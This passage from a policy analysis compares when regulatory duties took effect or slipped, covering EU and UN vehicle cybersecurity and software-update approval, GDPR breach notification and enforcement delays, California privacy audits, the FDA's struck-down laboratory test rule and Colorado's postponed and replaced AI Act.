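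An industry standard, ISO/SAE 21434, came out in August 2021, less than a year before the duty began. Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, says in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the regulation's requirements map closely onto the standard. The regulation mentions the standard only as an example of what assessors should know, so a late standard would not have left a legal gap.

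### Updates without a fresh approval

A carmaker may send out dozens of software updates over a car's life, and authorities could not examine each one. Regulation 156, reproduced in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, therefore requires them to certify the carmaker's procedure for handling updates. The certificate lasts up to three years. The European Commission justified this approach in 2022 by treating software updates as part of the production process.

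For every update, the maker must identify which cars it is for, check that it is compatible with them, and record which systems it may affect. The maker must then assess whether the update changes anything the authority relied on when approving the vehicle type. A fix to the music player normally would not, so the maker records its reasoning and sends the update out. An update that lengthens the braking distance would make earlier test results out of date, so the maker would have to notify the authority, which can accept the change under the existing approval or ask for a new test report.

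There are also rules for over-the-air updates. If an update fails halfway, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. If installing an update while driving would be unsafe, the maker must ensure that nobody can drive the car during the installation. The owner must be able to find out beforehand what an update is for and how long it will take.

When a carmaker's certificate under Regulation 156 expires, its existing vehicle type approvals stay valid. Under Regulation 155, however, expiry counts as a change to the approvals that depend on the certificate, and the authority may withdraw them. A carmaker that neglects its security procedures could therefore lose the right to sell its whole range.

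### The timetable

| Vehicles | Cybersecurity approval required from |
|---|---|
| New types of car, van, lorry and bus | 6 July 2022 |
| All newly registered cars, vans, lorries and buses | 7 July 2024 |
| New types made in small series or for special purposes | July 2024 |
| All new vehicles made in small series or for special purposes | July 2026 |
| New types of motorcycle and similar vehicles | 11 December 2027 |
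| New motorcycles of existing types | 11 June 2029 |

Neither date for ordinary vehicles slipped. In March 2021, a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis already gave them as July 2022 and July 2024 (Zastrow, 2021). The Commission reworded the relevant row of the EU law in 2022 but did not change the dates.

The record for software updates is less clear. The UK government's *EM on EU delegated regulation updating road vehicle approval framework* describes an EU act that would ban the registration of unapproved vehicles from 7 July 2024 if their makers can change approved features by update. The Vehicle Certification Agency's page, last updated in May 2026, gives 7 July 2026 for new complete vehicles. If the later date replaced the earlier one, this duty slipped by 24 months for existing types. So only the cybersecurity dates are firm evidence that a certification duty started on time.

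Small-series vehicles, which are made in limited numbers and include some sports cars, got later dates but no permanent exemption. A general EU rule also lets a member state register a limited number of end-of-series cars, which were built before their approval lapsed, normally for up to a year. This helps dealers clear unsold stock but does not let a maker keep producing the old model.

Motorcycles came later because UNECE only recently extended Regulation 155 to them. The European Commission set their first date to match the start of the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties. According to IGARR's *Adoption of cybersecurity rules for L-category vehicles* (2025), the legislature had left cars out of that Act because Regulation 155 already covered them.

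### Models that were not worth upgrading

The July 2024 date applied to every new car, including models designed long before the rules existed. Carmakers had to upgrade these older models or stop selling them in the EU. In December 2023, Porsche announced that it would withdraw the petrol Macan because converting it would cost too much, according to Carsifu's *Porsche to stop sales of Macan in EU due to cybersecurity rules* (2023). It planned to end sales in the spring so it could deliver the last cars in time for owners to register them.

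The press named nine models as withdrawn because of the rules. The research firm S&P Global Mobility checked the list in July 2024 and confirmed five: the Porsche Macan, Boxster and 718 Cayman, and the Audi R8 and TT. S&P's list omits Volkswagen's small electric e-Up, but Automotive News Europe's *Automakers, suppliers race to comply with cybersecurity rules for connected cars* (2023) reports that the rules contributed to its withdrawal.

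S&P Global Mobility estimated that upgrading an existing model can easily cost more than $1 million, even for a small car with few features. A $1 million upgrade adds $20 to the cost of each car if spread over 50,000 cars and $2,000 if spread over 500, so it made sense to drop models that sold slowly or were close to replacement. The cost for the Macan was probably far above $1 million, since it was not a rare car. Porsche also had electric models on the way. Lehbrink (2024), in *Porsche discontinues sales of Boxster and Cayman*, expected electric successors to those two as early as 2025.

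The Drive, a car magazine, reported that the Cayman GT4 RS and the Boxster Spyder RS could stay on sale because Porsche made so few of them. The small-series dates would have allowed this until July 2026 at the latest. Porsche also kept selling the Macan, Boxster and Cayman in the UK, according to Autocar's *UK keeps Porsches as EU cyber rules come in* (2024). The UK takes part in the UN system but had not made the rule compulsory for those cars.

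### Why the dates held

One possible reason is that the approval authorities already existed. Carmakers knew whom to apply to, and the authorities didn't need a long designation process first, as notified bodies did under the Medical Device Regulation. But the work was new. The Vehicle Certification Agency says the two regulations need a very different approach from conventional ones, with audits of management systems and interviews with staff. The first version of Italy's assessment method, the Italian Ministry of Sustainable Infrastructure and Mobility's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022), is dated 29 July 2022, 23 days after the duty began. In the meantime, carmakers could apply in another country. The EU's review of biocides also relied on existing national authorities but will finish at least 20 years late, so existing authorities can't be the whole explanation.

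The small number of applicants probably mattered more. Only vehicle makers can obtain approval under Regulation 155, and their suppliers have to meet security requirements through contracts with them. The authorities therefore deal with a limited group of mostly large companies that have applied for type approvals for years, whereas notified bodies had a long queue of mostly small device makers. A small caseload doesn't guarantee punctuality, since the US Environmental Protection Agency had only twenty chemicals to evaluate by 2023 and finished none on time. But the agency had to carry out those evaluations itself. A carmaker does its own risk assessment and testing, and the authority checks the result.

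Starting with new types also made the first date easy to keep, because a maker whose new model was not ready in July 2022 could postpone the launch and keep selling the old one for two years. The other requirements in the 2019 regulation support this explanation. The legislature told the Commission to publish the test procedures for several new driver-assistance systems at least 15 months before they became compulsory. For four of them, including speed warnings and crash data recorders, the Commission published only three to eleven months ahead, yet all four kept their July 2022 date for new types. By contrast, late technical detail contributed to the postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules.

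The Medical Device Regulation also started with new products, and its deadline for older models slipped furthest, so starting with new products doesn't by itself explain why the July 2024 deadline for existing car models held. Carmakers also had less time. They had 54 months from the 2019 regulation's entry into force to that deadline, while medical device makers had 84 months to replace their old certificates and still needed an extension.

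Certifying the maker's process may have saved some work, because a maker with twenty models needs only one approved management system. But each vehicle type also needs its own approval, so authorities still had to look at every model. Notified bodies likewise audit the maker's quality system and review individual products, and they fell behind. The saving is much clearer after the sale, when most updates need no approval.

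Cars already on the road didn't need the new approval either. Without that exemption the rule would have been unworkable, since the EU has roughly 250 million cars and many cannot receive security updates. But the Medical Device Regulation also exempts products already in use, so a hospital may keep using a pump it has already bought. Under both laws, the difficult cases were older models that makers wanted to keep selling.

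Two differences in how the laws treated that group seem more important. UNECE gave older designs an easier test. If a maker could show that it could not have developed a model under the new management system, it only had to show that it had adequately considered cybersecurity during development. It could also replace a required protection with another if the required one was not technically feasible. These allowances applied to approvals first issued before 1 July 2024 and to later extensions of them, so makers had a reason to apply before the deadline. The conditions on the medical device extension had a similar effect on applications in 2024.

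The other difference was whether buyers had substitutes for products that missed the deadline. A driver who could not buy a new petrol Macan could buy another car, and Hogg (2024) suggested that the gap might help Chinese brands. The loss fell mainly on Porsche, which had decided that the upgrade was not worth the money. If a maker withdraws a specialised implant, a patient may have no substitute, so health ministers backed an extension. Legislators can keep a deadline more easily when buyers can replace the products that fail to meet it.

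Several of these reasons applied at once, so a single case cannot isolate the effect of any one of them. Each of the first five, from existing authorities to the exemption for cars already on the road, was also present in at least one law that slipped. None of the laws that slipped combined few applicants, an easier test for old designs and replaceable products.

### Weaknesses

The rules took effect on time, but that doesn't show that cars have become harder to hack. The withdrawn models and upgrade costs indicate how much the rules required of makers, but they don't measure how many attacks the rules prevented. Makers' yearly reports to the authorities might help to answer that, but the regulation doesn't require the authorities to publish them. The Commission must evaluate the safety measures in the 2019 regulation by 7 July 2027, and could use that evaluation to compare attacks on approved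 and unapproved types.

The approval process could also reward good paperwork. An authority checks the management system largely through documents and interviews, and tests only a sample of the protections, sometimes together with the maker. The maker decides whether an update matters enough to notify the authority, even though it has an incentive to ship new features quickly. The authority can inspect the maker's records afterwards, but by then the software is already in people's cars.

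Authorities don't seem to trust one another's audits completely. Several delegations at a UN working party meeting opposed automatic mutual recognition of the management-system certificates, according to minutes on the website GlobalAutoRegs, though industry representatives saw cases where it could be useful. Some of the opposition may have been for legal reasons rather than distrust. Still, carmakers can choose where to apply, so a lenient authority could attract applicants. The shared database and common interpretation reduce this risk but don't remove it.

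Enforcement is weakest once a model goes out of production. The maker must keep monitoring it until the last car is scrapped, which may be 20 years later. But the authority's main sanction is to withdraw an approval, and a maker no longer needs approval for a model it has stopped building. The authority could also withdraw the company's certificate, which would threaten its current models, but that would be a drastic response to a missing patch for an old car. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working party received a request in May 2026 for guidance on the legal basis for duties after production ends and on which authority they concern.

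Other details were still open in 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN task force reported on 20 May that it had reviewed proposals on the continued validity of approvals and on issuing certificates. It had also set up a group to work out separate approvals for components. These could let a supplier have its part checked once instead of answering to each carmaker, but they would also add applicants to a system that has coped partly because it has few applicants.

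### The United States: crash reports before standards

The United States helped chair the UN task force on cybersecurity and software updates, according to Zastrow, but does not apply the resulting rules at home. The trade magazine Automotive World explains that American carmakers certify their own vehicles and that the country does not officially recognise UN approvals. No federal safety standard covers cybersecurity, though the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has issued voluntary guidance on it. An American company still needs UN approval for the cars it sells in the EU.

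NHTSA began with a runtime duty for automated driving. Its Standing General Order of June 2021 required more than a hundred named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, or driver assistance that steers and controls speed at the same time. Reportable crashes included those in which someone died or went to hospital. Companies initially had one day after learning of the most serious crashes to report them.

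The agency could do this quickly because it used its existing powers to demand information and did not have to write a vehicle standard first. It only had to decide which crashes counted, when reports were due and where to send them. It has since amended the order several times, and in 2025 it extended the one-day limit to five days. At that point, four years after the first reports, it still had no pre-market standard specific to automated driving. A UN regulation on automated driving, by contrast, requires a safety case before approval.

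The American sequence fits the claim that runtime duties come first, but no deadline slipped, because NHTSA had never set a date for a pre-market standard. A pre-market test would also avoid a limitation of the crash reports, which do not include the distance each fleet has driven. A company with many reported crashes may therefore have a dangerous system or simply many cars on the road.

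## Runtime duties that start on time and are enforced late: data protection

Unlike American crash reporting for automated driving, which began without any pre-market standard, EU data protection law had a pre-market duty and dropped most of it. From the late 1990s, companies had to notify a national authority before they processed personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. In 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced most of those notices with duties that apply for as long as a company holds the data. The new duties started on schedule, but authorities took years to decide some of the largest cases.

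### Forms filed before processing

Under the 1995 Data Protection Directive, a company had to notify its national authority before any processing operation, according to a summary on EU Monitor. A shoe shop that wanted to keep its customers' names, addresses and orders on a computer in 1999 would have sent in a form stating who it was, why it wanted the data, who would receive them and roughly how it would keep them secure. The authority would have entered the details in a public register. This was a filing duty, because the shop would not have had to wait for approval.

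Only processing with specific risks, such as a blacklist that could exclude people from a contract, needed a check by the authority before it began. Member states decided which kinds of processing these were and could exempt routine processing from the notice requirement.

Parliament and the Council abolished the general reporting requirement when they adopted the GDPR in 2016. Their reason, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Recital 89 Elimination of the general reporting requirement*, was that the notices took time and money but did not always protect people better. In a 1999 form, a shop described what it intended to do with personal data, so an authority could learn little from the form about what happened to the data in 2005.

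### Duties that last as long as the data

Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe the GDPR as extending and refining the 1995 rules, so companies and authorities did not start from nothing. The law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces the GDPR's text in *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025).

The shoe shop, now a large online retailer, must keep a written record of what data it holds, why it holds them, who receives them and, where possible, when it will delete them. The record contains much the same information as the old form, but the shop keeps it and shows it to the authority on request.

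Under the GDPR, a shop that discovers a thief has copied its customer file must tell the data protection authority within 72 hours where feasible, though it can send details later. It may skip this report only if the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk is high, the shop must normally tell the customers as well.

Impact assessments have features of both kinds of duty. Before the shop starts processing that is likely to be high-risk, such as scoring customers to decide who may buy on credit, it must describe the processing, assess the risks and choose measures to reduce them. That makes the assessment a pre-market duty. But the shop does the work itself, the authority usually doesn't see the result, and the shop must review the assessment when the risks change.

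Prior consultation is what remains of the old advance check. If the assessment shows that the risk would stay high despite the shop's measures, the shop must consult the authority before it starts processing. The shop itself decides whether its measures have lowered the risk enough to avoid a consultation. The authority has eight weeks to give written advice, can add six more for complex cases, and can forbid the processing. If it doesn't reply in time, the shop can generally go ahead, although the authority may still step in later.

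Ó Fathaigh records that all of these duties began to apply on 25 May 2018, when the directive lapsed. None slipped, including the two that companies must meet before processing starts. The GDPR therefore counts against the claim that legislatures schedule runtime duties first. It also shows that pre-market duties can start on time, though only when they don't depend on a standard or a certificate.

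Databases already in use had to comply by the same day, without long extensions like those given to older medical devices. The authorities made one allowance in guidelines from 2017, asking for an impact assessment of existing processing only if its risks had changed.

### A voluntary certificate, four years later

The GDPR also created a certificate that companies can obtain to help show that they comply. According to a factsheet from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026), a certification body grants the certificate after checking the company against a set of criteria. A national authority must approve the criteria for a national scheme, and the EDPB, which brings together the national authorities, must approve them for a Europe-wide seal.

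Europrivacy, a general scheme run from Luxembourg, was the first Europe-wide seal, as the Luxembourg regulator CNPD confirmed in *European Data Protection Seal* (2022). The EDPB approved Europrivacy's criteria in *Opinion 28/2022 on the Europrivacy criteria of certification* (2022) on 10 October 2022, more than four years and four months after the mandatory duties began.

The legislature never set a date for certificates, and nobody needs one to process data, so the delay isn't a slip. If the legislature had made certificates compulsory from May 2018, companies would have had no Europe-wide scheme to apply to until late 2022. Making them compulsory might have sped up the work, but in medical devices, where certificates were compulsory, the work still took far longer than planned.

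Certification still seems to be a minor part of the system. *GDPR and Data Protection Act certifications* (2026), a map by the French regulator CNIL, lists 13 schemes as of January 2026. One of them had not started, and two certify data protection officers' skills or training providers. The map is only a rough guide to use because it counts schemes rather than certificates, and one popular scheme could serve thousands of companies. Schemes are still gaining uses. In April 2026 the EDPB approved a version of Europrivacy for sending data outside Europe, according to PPC Land's *Europrivacy gets EU seal of approval as a data transfer tool* (2026).

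Companies have limited reason to seek certification quickly. A certificate lasts at most three years and does not reduce the holder's responsibility to comply, although an authority must take it into account when deciding on a fine.

### More than 400 breach notices a day

Companies do send many breach notices. The law firm DLA Piper surveys authorities every year, and DLA Piper (2025) found an average of 363 notices a day in the year to January 2025, up from 335 the year before. DLA Piper (2026) reported more than 400 a day, the highest average since the GDPR began to apply.

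These figures show that the duty works in practice, but not how many companies obey it, because nobody knows how many breaches companies discover and don't report. A rise in notices can mean more breaches, better compliance or both. In its 2025 survey, DLA Piper suspected that the slow growth reflected companies' growing wariness of reporting, since a notice can lead to an investigation, a fine and claims for compensation.

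### Complaints from the first week

Enforcement against the largest companies was often slow. In the first days of the GDPR, two campaign groups, noyb in Austria and La Quadrature du Net in France, filed complaints about how large technology companies obtained permission to use people's data. Three of the results show how widely the timing varied:

| Company | Authority in charge | Fine | Decision published | Time since the complaint |
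|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | France, acting alone | €50 million | January 2019 | 8 months |
| Amazon | Luxembourg, with other authorities | €746 million | July 2021 | 38 months |
| Facebook and Instagram | Ireland, with other authorities | €390 million | January 2023 | 55 months |

France could act alone because it found that Google's Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions. The other cases went through the GDPR's "one-stop shop". Under this system, the authority in the country of a company's main European office leads the case and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If they object and the authorities cannot agree, the EDPB decides. In the Facebook and Instagram cases, Ireland took about 41 months to produce a draft, and the dispute over it took most of the remaining 14.

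Three cases are too few to separate the effect of the procedure from differences in the companies, the legal questions and the regulators. But the French case shows that an authority could decide a large case within a year of the start date. According to *EU lawmakers announce deal on cross-border GDPR enforcement procedures*, a report from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the European Commission blamed weak cross-border enforcement on inconsistent application, differing national procedures and limited resources.

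A case can also continue after a fine is imposed. Amazon appealed its fine, and a Luxembourg court upheld it on 18 March 2025, almost seven years after the complaint. In January 2026, DLA Piper wrote that the company was reportedly considering a further appeal. In Ireland, the regulator can collect a fine only after a court has confirmed it. By DLA Piper's count, authorities imposed €7.1 billion in fines between May 2018 and 10 January 2026, but companies may have paid far less.

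### Deadlines for the authorities

The EU has now given the authorities deadlines of their own. The Commission proposed a regulation on cross-border procedure in July 2023, and Parliament and the Council adopted it on 26 November 2025 (Pingen, 2026, *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*). An investigation should normally take no more than 15 months, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. The 41 months Ireland took on Facebook and Instagram would have exceeded even the longer limit by 14 months.

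The relief will come slowly. The regulation entered into force on 1 January 2026 but applies only to investigations opened after 2 April 2027, according to McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*. A complex case opened that month could run until July 2029 without exceeding the limit. The regulation does not cover purely domestic cases, according to Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*, and its deadlines do not bind the courts that hear appeals.

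### Does the bottleneck move to enforcement?

This history may mean that replacing a pre-market duty with a runtime duty moves the bottleneck from certification to enforcement. The 55 months for Facebook and Instagram happen to equal the longest extension the EU gave to lower-risk medical devices with old certificates. In both cases, the public waited that long for an outside decision.

Late enforcement differs legally from a late start, however, because an authority cannot punish a company for breaking a rule that does not yet apply. Facebook had to comply with the GDPR from its first day in 2018, so Ireland could fine the company in 2023 for what it had done since then. Companies that expect such a fine have a reason to comply early.

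How strong that reason is depends partly on speed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that ignoring a duty saves a company €10 million a year, and that it faces a 50% chance of a €50 million fine, after which it has to comply. The expected fine is:

0.5 × €50 million = €25 million

If the authority decides after two years, the company has saved €20 million and would have done better to comply. If it decides after seven years, the company has saved €70 million and profited from breaking the law. The break-even point is two and a half years. This calculation overstates the reward for waiting, because a real authority can raise a fine for a long breach and customers can claim compensation. It still shows why a duty can apply on time and have a weak effect for years.

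Enforcement also needs less capacity than certification, because a notified body has to examine every application it accepts, while an authority can choose a few cases and rely on other companies to take notice. More than 400 companies a day send breach notices, the great majority without an authority first taking them to court. If one large case in ten led to a quick, well-publicised decision, many smaller companies might comply without one.

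Laws that require certification need enforcement too, so removing certification does not simply move the bottleneck to enforcement. The French maker of faulty breast implants had a valid certificate, and it took an inspection to stop the company. Without a check before sale, enforcement is the main outside check, so any shortage of it matters more. The GDPR's 1995 predecessor offers little comparison, because its public register of forms was not much of a check either.

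### California: rights in 2020, audits from 2028

California's runtime duties also took effect before its assessment and audit duties. From January 2020, its privacy law gave consumers the right to see and delete the data that companies hold on them, and to stop companies selling it. In November 2020 voters approved an amending law that required a new regulator to write rules on risk assessments and cybersecurity audits by July 2022. The regulator finished these rules in September 2025, more than three years late.

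The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, with extra time for some duties, according to California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The law firm Alston & Bird lists when companies that must carry out audits have to file for the first time:

| Company's annual revenue | First audit filing due |
|---|---|
| More than $100 million in 2026 | 1 April 2028 |
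| $50 million to $100 million in 2027 | 1 April 2029 |
| Less than $50 million in 2028 | 1 April 2030 |

The largest companies will therefore make their first audit filing more than eight years after the consumer rights began, and the smallest more than ten. California, like the EU with chemicals, starts with the largest companies. Each company files its own statement that it has completed the audit, so this is a filing duty, although the regulator calls the statement a "certification". The auditor may be an employee if sufficiently independent.

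Risk assessments are closer to a pre-market duty. A company must complete one before it begins risky processing and review it at least every three years, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Finalizes Pivotal CCPA Regulations on AI Cyber Audits and Risk Governance*. This has applied to new processing since 1 January 2026. Companies again get more time for processing that was already under way, with assessments due by the end of 2027. The first filing, due on 1 April 2028, contains only a summary and a statement that the company did the assessments.

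None of these filing dates has slipped. Voters never set a date for the first audit, so the regulator's three-year delay in writing the rules doesn't count as a slip, although it had the same effect on consumers. Duties often slip this way when an agency has to write a rule first, as with the American reports on PFAS chemicals. The consumer rights needed less preparation, because a company can delete someone's data without an agreed method for auditing its security.

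### Cutting the duties back

Legislatures can also weaken a runtime duty after it has started. In May 2025 the Commission proposed exempting companies with fewer than 750 employees from keeping records unless their processing was likely to be high-risk. The GDPR set the limit at 250 employees, with broad exceptions.

The larger change is in the Digital Omnibus, the November 2025 package whose AI part postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. EU governments agreed their position on the data part on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Companies would have to notify the authority only of breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours instead of 72 to do so (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026).

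The extra day to report a breach probably matters least. A lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026) expected it to make very little difference for most companies, because early reports are brief anyway. The higher threshold could remove many notices, though nobody has published how many of the 400 daily notices concern a high risk. Companies would then mainly notify authorities of breaches they already have to explain to their customers.

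According to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the authorities support both changes. A notice about one misdirected email takes up staff time that an authority could spend on a serious case, so fewer notices might even speed up enforcement. But a company has to judge the risk in the first days, when it knows least, and it has an interest in judging it low. The GDPR requires companies to document every breach internally, so an authority could check those judgements later if the legislature keeps that requirement and the authority has enough staff.

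Slip does not measure a change like this, because the breach duty would still have started on time while covering fewer breaches than the legislature first intended.

None of the data changes is law yet. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that ambassadors failed to agree on a text on 7 October but settled their position two weeks later, and that members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Cornelißen reports that Parliament will probably settle its own position in February 2027, and the two sides can begin to negotiate only after that.

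## How deadlines get moved: threatened shortages and expected delay

An online shop that is late with a breach notice can keep trading while the authority investigates, but a company without a required certificate has to stop selling. If a certification duty is about to start and many companies aren't ready, the legislature has to choose between letting their products leave the market and moving the date.

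Keeping a deadline is politically riskier for a legislature than moving it. If hospitals run short of a catheter because the date was kept, doctors and newspapers will notice within weeks and blame the law. Hardly anyone will connect the vote to move the date with an injury from an uncertified catheter two years later. The number of late companies also matters, because customers of a single unready company can turn to competitors, as drivers could when Porsche withdrew the petrol Macan, but may have nowhere to go when most makers of a product are unready.

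Runtime duties seldom force regulators to choose between a delay and a shortage. A pump maker that has no reporting system on the start date is breaking the law, but hospitals still get their pumps. The authority can warn the maker, fine it or give it a few more weeks without a change in the law. So companies that want more time to build a reporting system can't point to a shortage. A few runtime duties could cause one, such as a duty to supply security updates for products that cannot receive them. The AI Act's monitoring duties slipped for another reason, because they depend on the pre-market chapter's definition of a high-risk system.

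### A model of who prepares

Companies know that legislatures dislike shortages, and this affects how many of them prepare. The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A company has to spend *c* to be ready for a deadline. If the deadline holds and the company is not ready, it loses *L*, for instance the profit on a product it can no longer sell. If the company thinks the deadline will hold with probability *h*, it prepares when

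h × L > c

Suppose that preparing costs every company €1 million, and that losses from being unprepared when the deadline takes effect are spread evenly between zero and €5 million, because some companies depend on the product more than others. If the deadline is certain, the 80% of companies with more than €1 million at stake prepare. If companies see a 50% chance of postponement, only the 60% with more than €2 million at stake prepare. At an 80% chance, a company would need more than €5 million at stake, so none prepare.

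Now suppose that the legislature postpones whenever fewer than 70% of companies are ready. If companies put the chance of postponement at 20%, 75% of them prepare and the date holds. If a trade association's campaign for more time persuades them that the chance is 40%, only 67% prepare and the legislature postpones. The law and the cost of complying are the same in both cases, so the postponement results from companies' higher expectation of delay. In this example, the legislature postpones if companies put the chance of postponement above one in three.

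The model overstates the effect if the duty will come back unchanged. It treats preparation as wasted after a postponement, but a company that was ready for 2026 is usually still ready for 2027. Waiting then saves only the use of the money in the meantime. If money costs 10% a year and companies expect the duty to return for certain a year later, paying later costs about €0.9 million in today's money, and a company prepares when (in millions of euros)

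h × L + (1 − h) × 0.9 > 1

| Chance of postponement | Share preparing if postponement wastes the work | Share preparing if the same duty returns a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 33% | 70% | 79% |
| 50% | 60% | 78% |
| 80% | 0% | 72% |

With a four-year postponement, the last figure would fall to a little over half. But companies have much more reason to wait if they expect the legislature to weaken or repeal a duty than if they expect only a later date. These expectations are hard to separate, because a postponement gives opponents time to reopen the law. The European Commission proposed lighter rules for medical devices while many makers were still using their extension.

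When a deadline is moved, companies that prepared on time have already spent the money, while competitors can sell similar products without that cost. A European device maker that got its certificate in 2022 has to renew it by 2027 under current law, whereas a competitor with an old certificate may not need its first new one until the end of 2028. A company that has been through this once will probably be slower to prepare the next time.

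### Credible commitment and missed deadlines

Economists treat this as a problem of credible commitment. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) gives the example of a flood plain. A government that wants nobody to build houses there could announce that it will not pay for flood defences. But people expect the government to protect the houses once they are standing, so they build. Refusing to pay is the best policy before anyone builds, but not afterwards. A legislature that has announced a certification date faces the same problem when many companies are not ready for it.

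Banks offer a closer parallel. *Too Many to Fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) argues that a regulator can let a few banks fail because the surviving banks can buy them. If many fail together, the regulator is better off rescuing some, which gives banks a reason to take the same risks as their rivals. Device makers facing a certification deadline are likewise safer if they are late together. Neither work deals with product safety, and a device maker that misses a deadline may not have planned to, but the incentive is similar.

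Companies also have to guess whether a public body will deliver the rules or standards they need. A 1985 study by the Environmental and Energy Study Institute and the Environmental Law Institute found that the EPA had met only 14% of the deadlines Congress had set for it. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) found that deadlines speed up federal agencies, but only modestly. When an American agency misses a deadline, opponents can sue, but the court will normally set a new one, so the agency loses little. Companies waiting for its rules must still meet their own deadline with less time to prepare, which gives them a good argument for postponement.

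### Laboratory tests in the United States

Courts can also remove a deadline. A laboratory-developed test is a diagnostic test that a single laboratory makes and uses itself, often in a hospital. The FDA regarded these tests as medical devices but for decades generally did not enforce the device rules against them. In May 2024 it issued a rule to end this leniency over four years, in five stages:

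| Start | Main duties |
|---|---|
| 6 May 2025 | Reporting injuries, malfunctions and recalls, and keeping complaint files |
| 6 May 2026 | Registration and labelling |
| 6 May 2027 | Remaining quality-system requirements |
| 6 November 2027 | Pre-market review of high-risk tests |
| 6 May 2028 | Pre-market review of other tests that need it |

Under the FDA's plan, incident reporting would have started 30 months before the first pre-market reviews. The FDA also intended to exempt most tests already in use from pre-market review, but not from incident reporting. The EU treats older medical devices similarly, but gives them extra years to comply instead of an open-ended exemption.

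Two groups of plaintiffs sued within months. One of them, the Association for Molecular Pathology, called the rule "a historically unprecedented power grab", according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Court Vacates FDA’s Laboratory Developed Test (LDT) Final Rule*. On 31 March 2025 Sean Jordan, a federal judge in Texas, struck down the whole rule, holding that the FDA had no authority to regulate laboratory developed tests as devices. Ropes & Gray's *District Court Embraces Loper Bright and Overturns FDA Laboratory Developed Test Rule* (2025) explains that he relied on Loper Bright, a Supreme Court decision issued less than two months after the FDA's rule. That decision told courts to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies. The FDA did not appeal, and in September 2025 it restored the old wording of its regulations.

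The FDA's schedule supports the claim that regulators start runtime duties first. The ruling doesn't show which kind of duty slips more, because it struck down both kinds at once, five weeks before the first duty was due to start. Starting incident reporting sooner would have produced some reports, but the duty would still have been struck down, since the judge's reasoning applied to every device requirement.

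This was the model's worst case for laboratories, in which the duty never returns. A laboratory that had set up complaint files for May 2025 could still use them for its own quality control. One that had started collecting clinical evidence for a 2027 review had probably spent far more for little benefit, while laboratories that had waited lost nothing.

### The Colorado AI Act

Colorado's legislature postponed the state's 2024 AI law, then replaced it before it took effect. The original law covered AI used in decisions about things like jobs, loans and housing. It would have required employers to run risk-management programmes, carry out impact assessments and disclose information about algorithmic discrimination, according to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026).

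| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Governor Jared Polis signs the law, due to start on 1 February 2026 |
| 28 August 2025 | Polis signs a bill moving the start to 30 June 2026 |
| 9 April 2026 | Elon Musk's AI company xAI sues to stop the law |
| 27 April 2026 | A federal court suspends enforcement, with the state's agreement |
| 14 May 2026 | Polis signs a narrower replacement, due to start on 1 January 2027 |

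Before the first postponement of Colorado's AI Act, Governor Polis was worried about the law's cost to businesses and to state and local government, according to Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025). Legislators had failed to agree on amendments in 2025 and wanted to try again in 2026, as Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated* (2025) reported. Shortages had little to do with the postponement, since an employer without an impact assessment could have gone back to reading CVs by hand.

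Employers therefore had reason to expect that the law would be weakened as well as delayed. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Law Delay Keeps Employers Guessing What’s Ahead* (2025) described them as in "compliance limbo". It is hard to know how many stopped preparing, because the law did not require employers to file their assessments with the state.

Companies that waited to comply with Colorado's AI Act avoided work that its replacement does not require. The replacement took only 13 days from introduction to signature. It leaves out the risk-management programmes, the impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026). An employer that wrote impact assessments early can now use them only for other purposes, such as California's risk assessments.

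Most of the remaining duties apply when a company uses the software or afterwards. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a bank that uses software to help decide on loans must tell applicants so. If it turns someone down, it has 30 days to explain the software's role. The applicant can then ask the bank to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person reconsider the decision. The software's developer must give the bank documentation of the software's intended uses and known limitations, which is closer to a pre-market duty.

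The explanation and correction duties existed in some form in the 2024 law, so if they take effect on 1 January 2027, their slip will be 11 months. Colorado repealed the impact assessment duties, so they have no start date. The state thus kept more of the runtime duties than of the duties to assess a system. This fits the general claim, although slip does not measure repeals.

### Colorado's next deadline

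Even the January date is uncertain in practice. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) also covers any replacement law enacted in the same legislative session, including the new law. It bars the attorney general from acting on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law. xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to make that request. Unless the court changed its order first, a ruling on 1 June 2027, for example, would let the attorney general pursue only violations after 15 June, and the duties would have slipped by more than 16 months.

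The attorney general also has to write rules by 1 January 2027, the day the law starts. He was still taking comments on a draft on 26 October 2026. Under the text, the law starts on 1 January even if the rules aren't finished, although Davis Polk suggests that it will start only if they are. If the rules are late, companies will have to meet their duties without the guidance.

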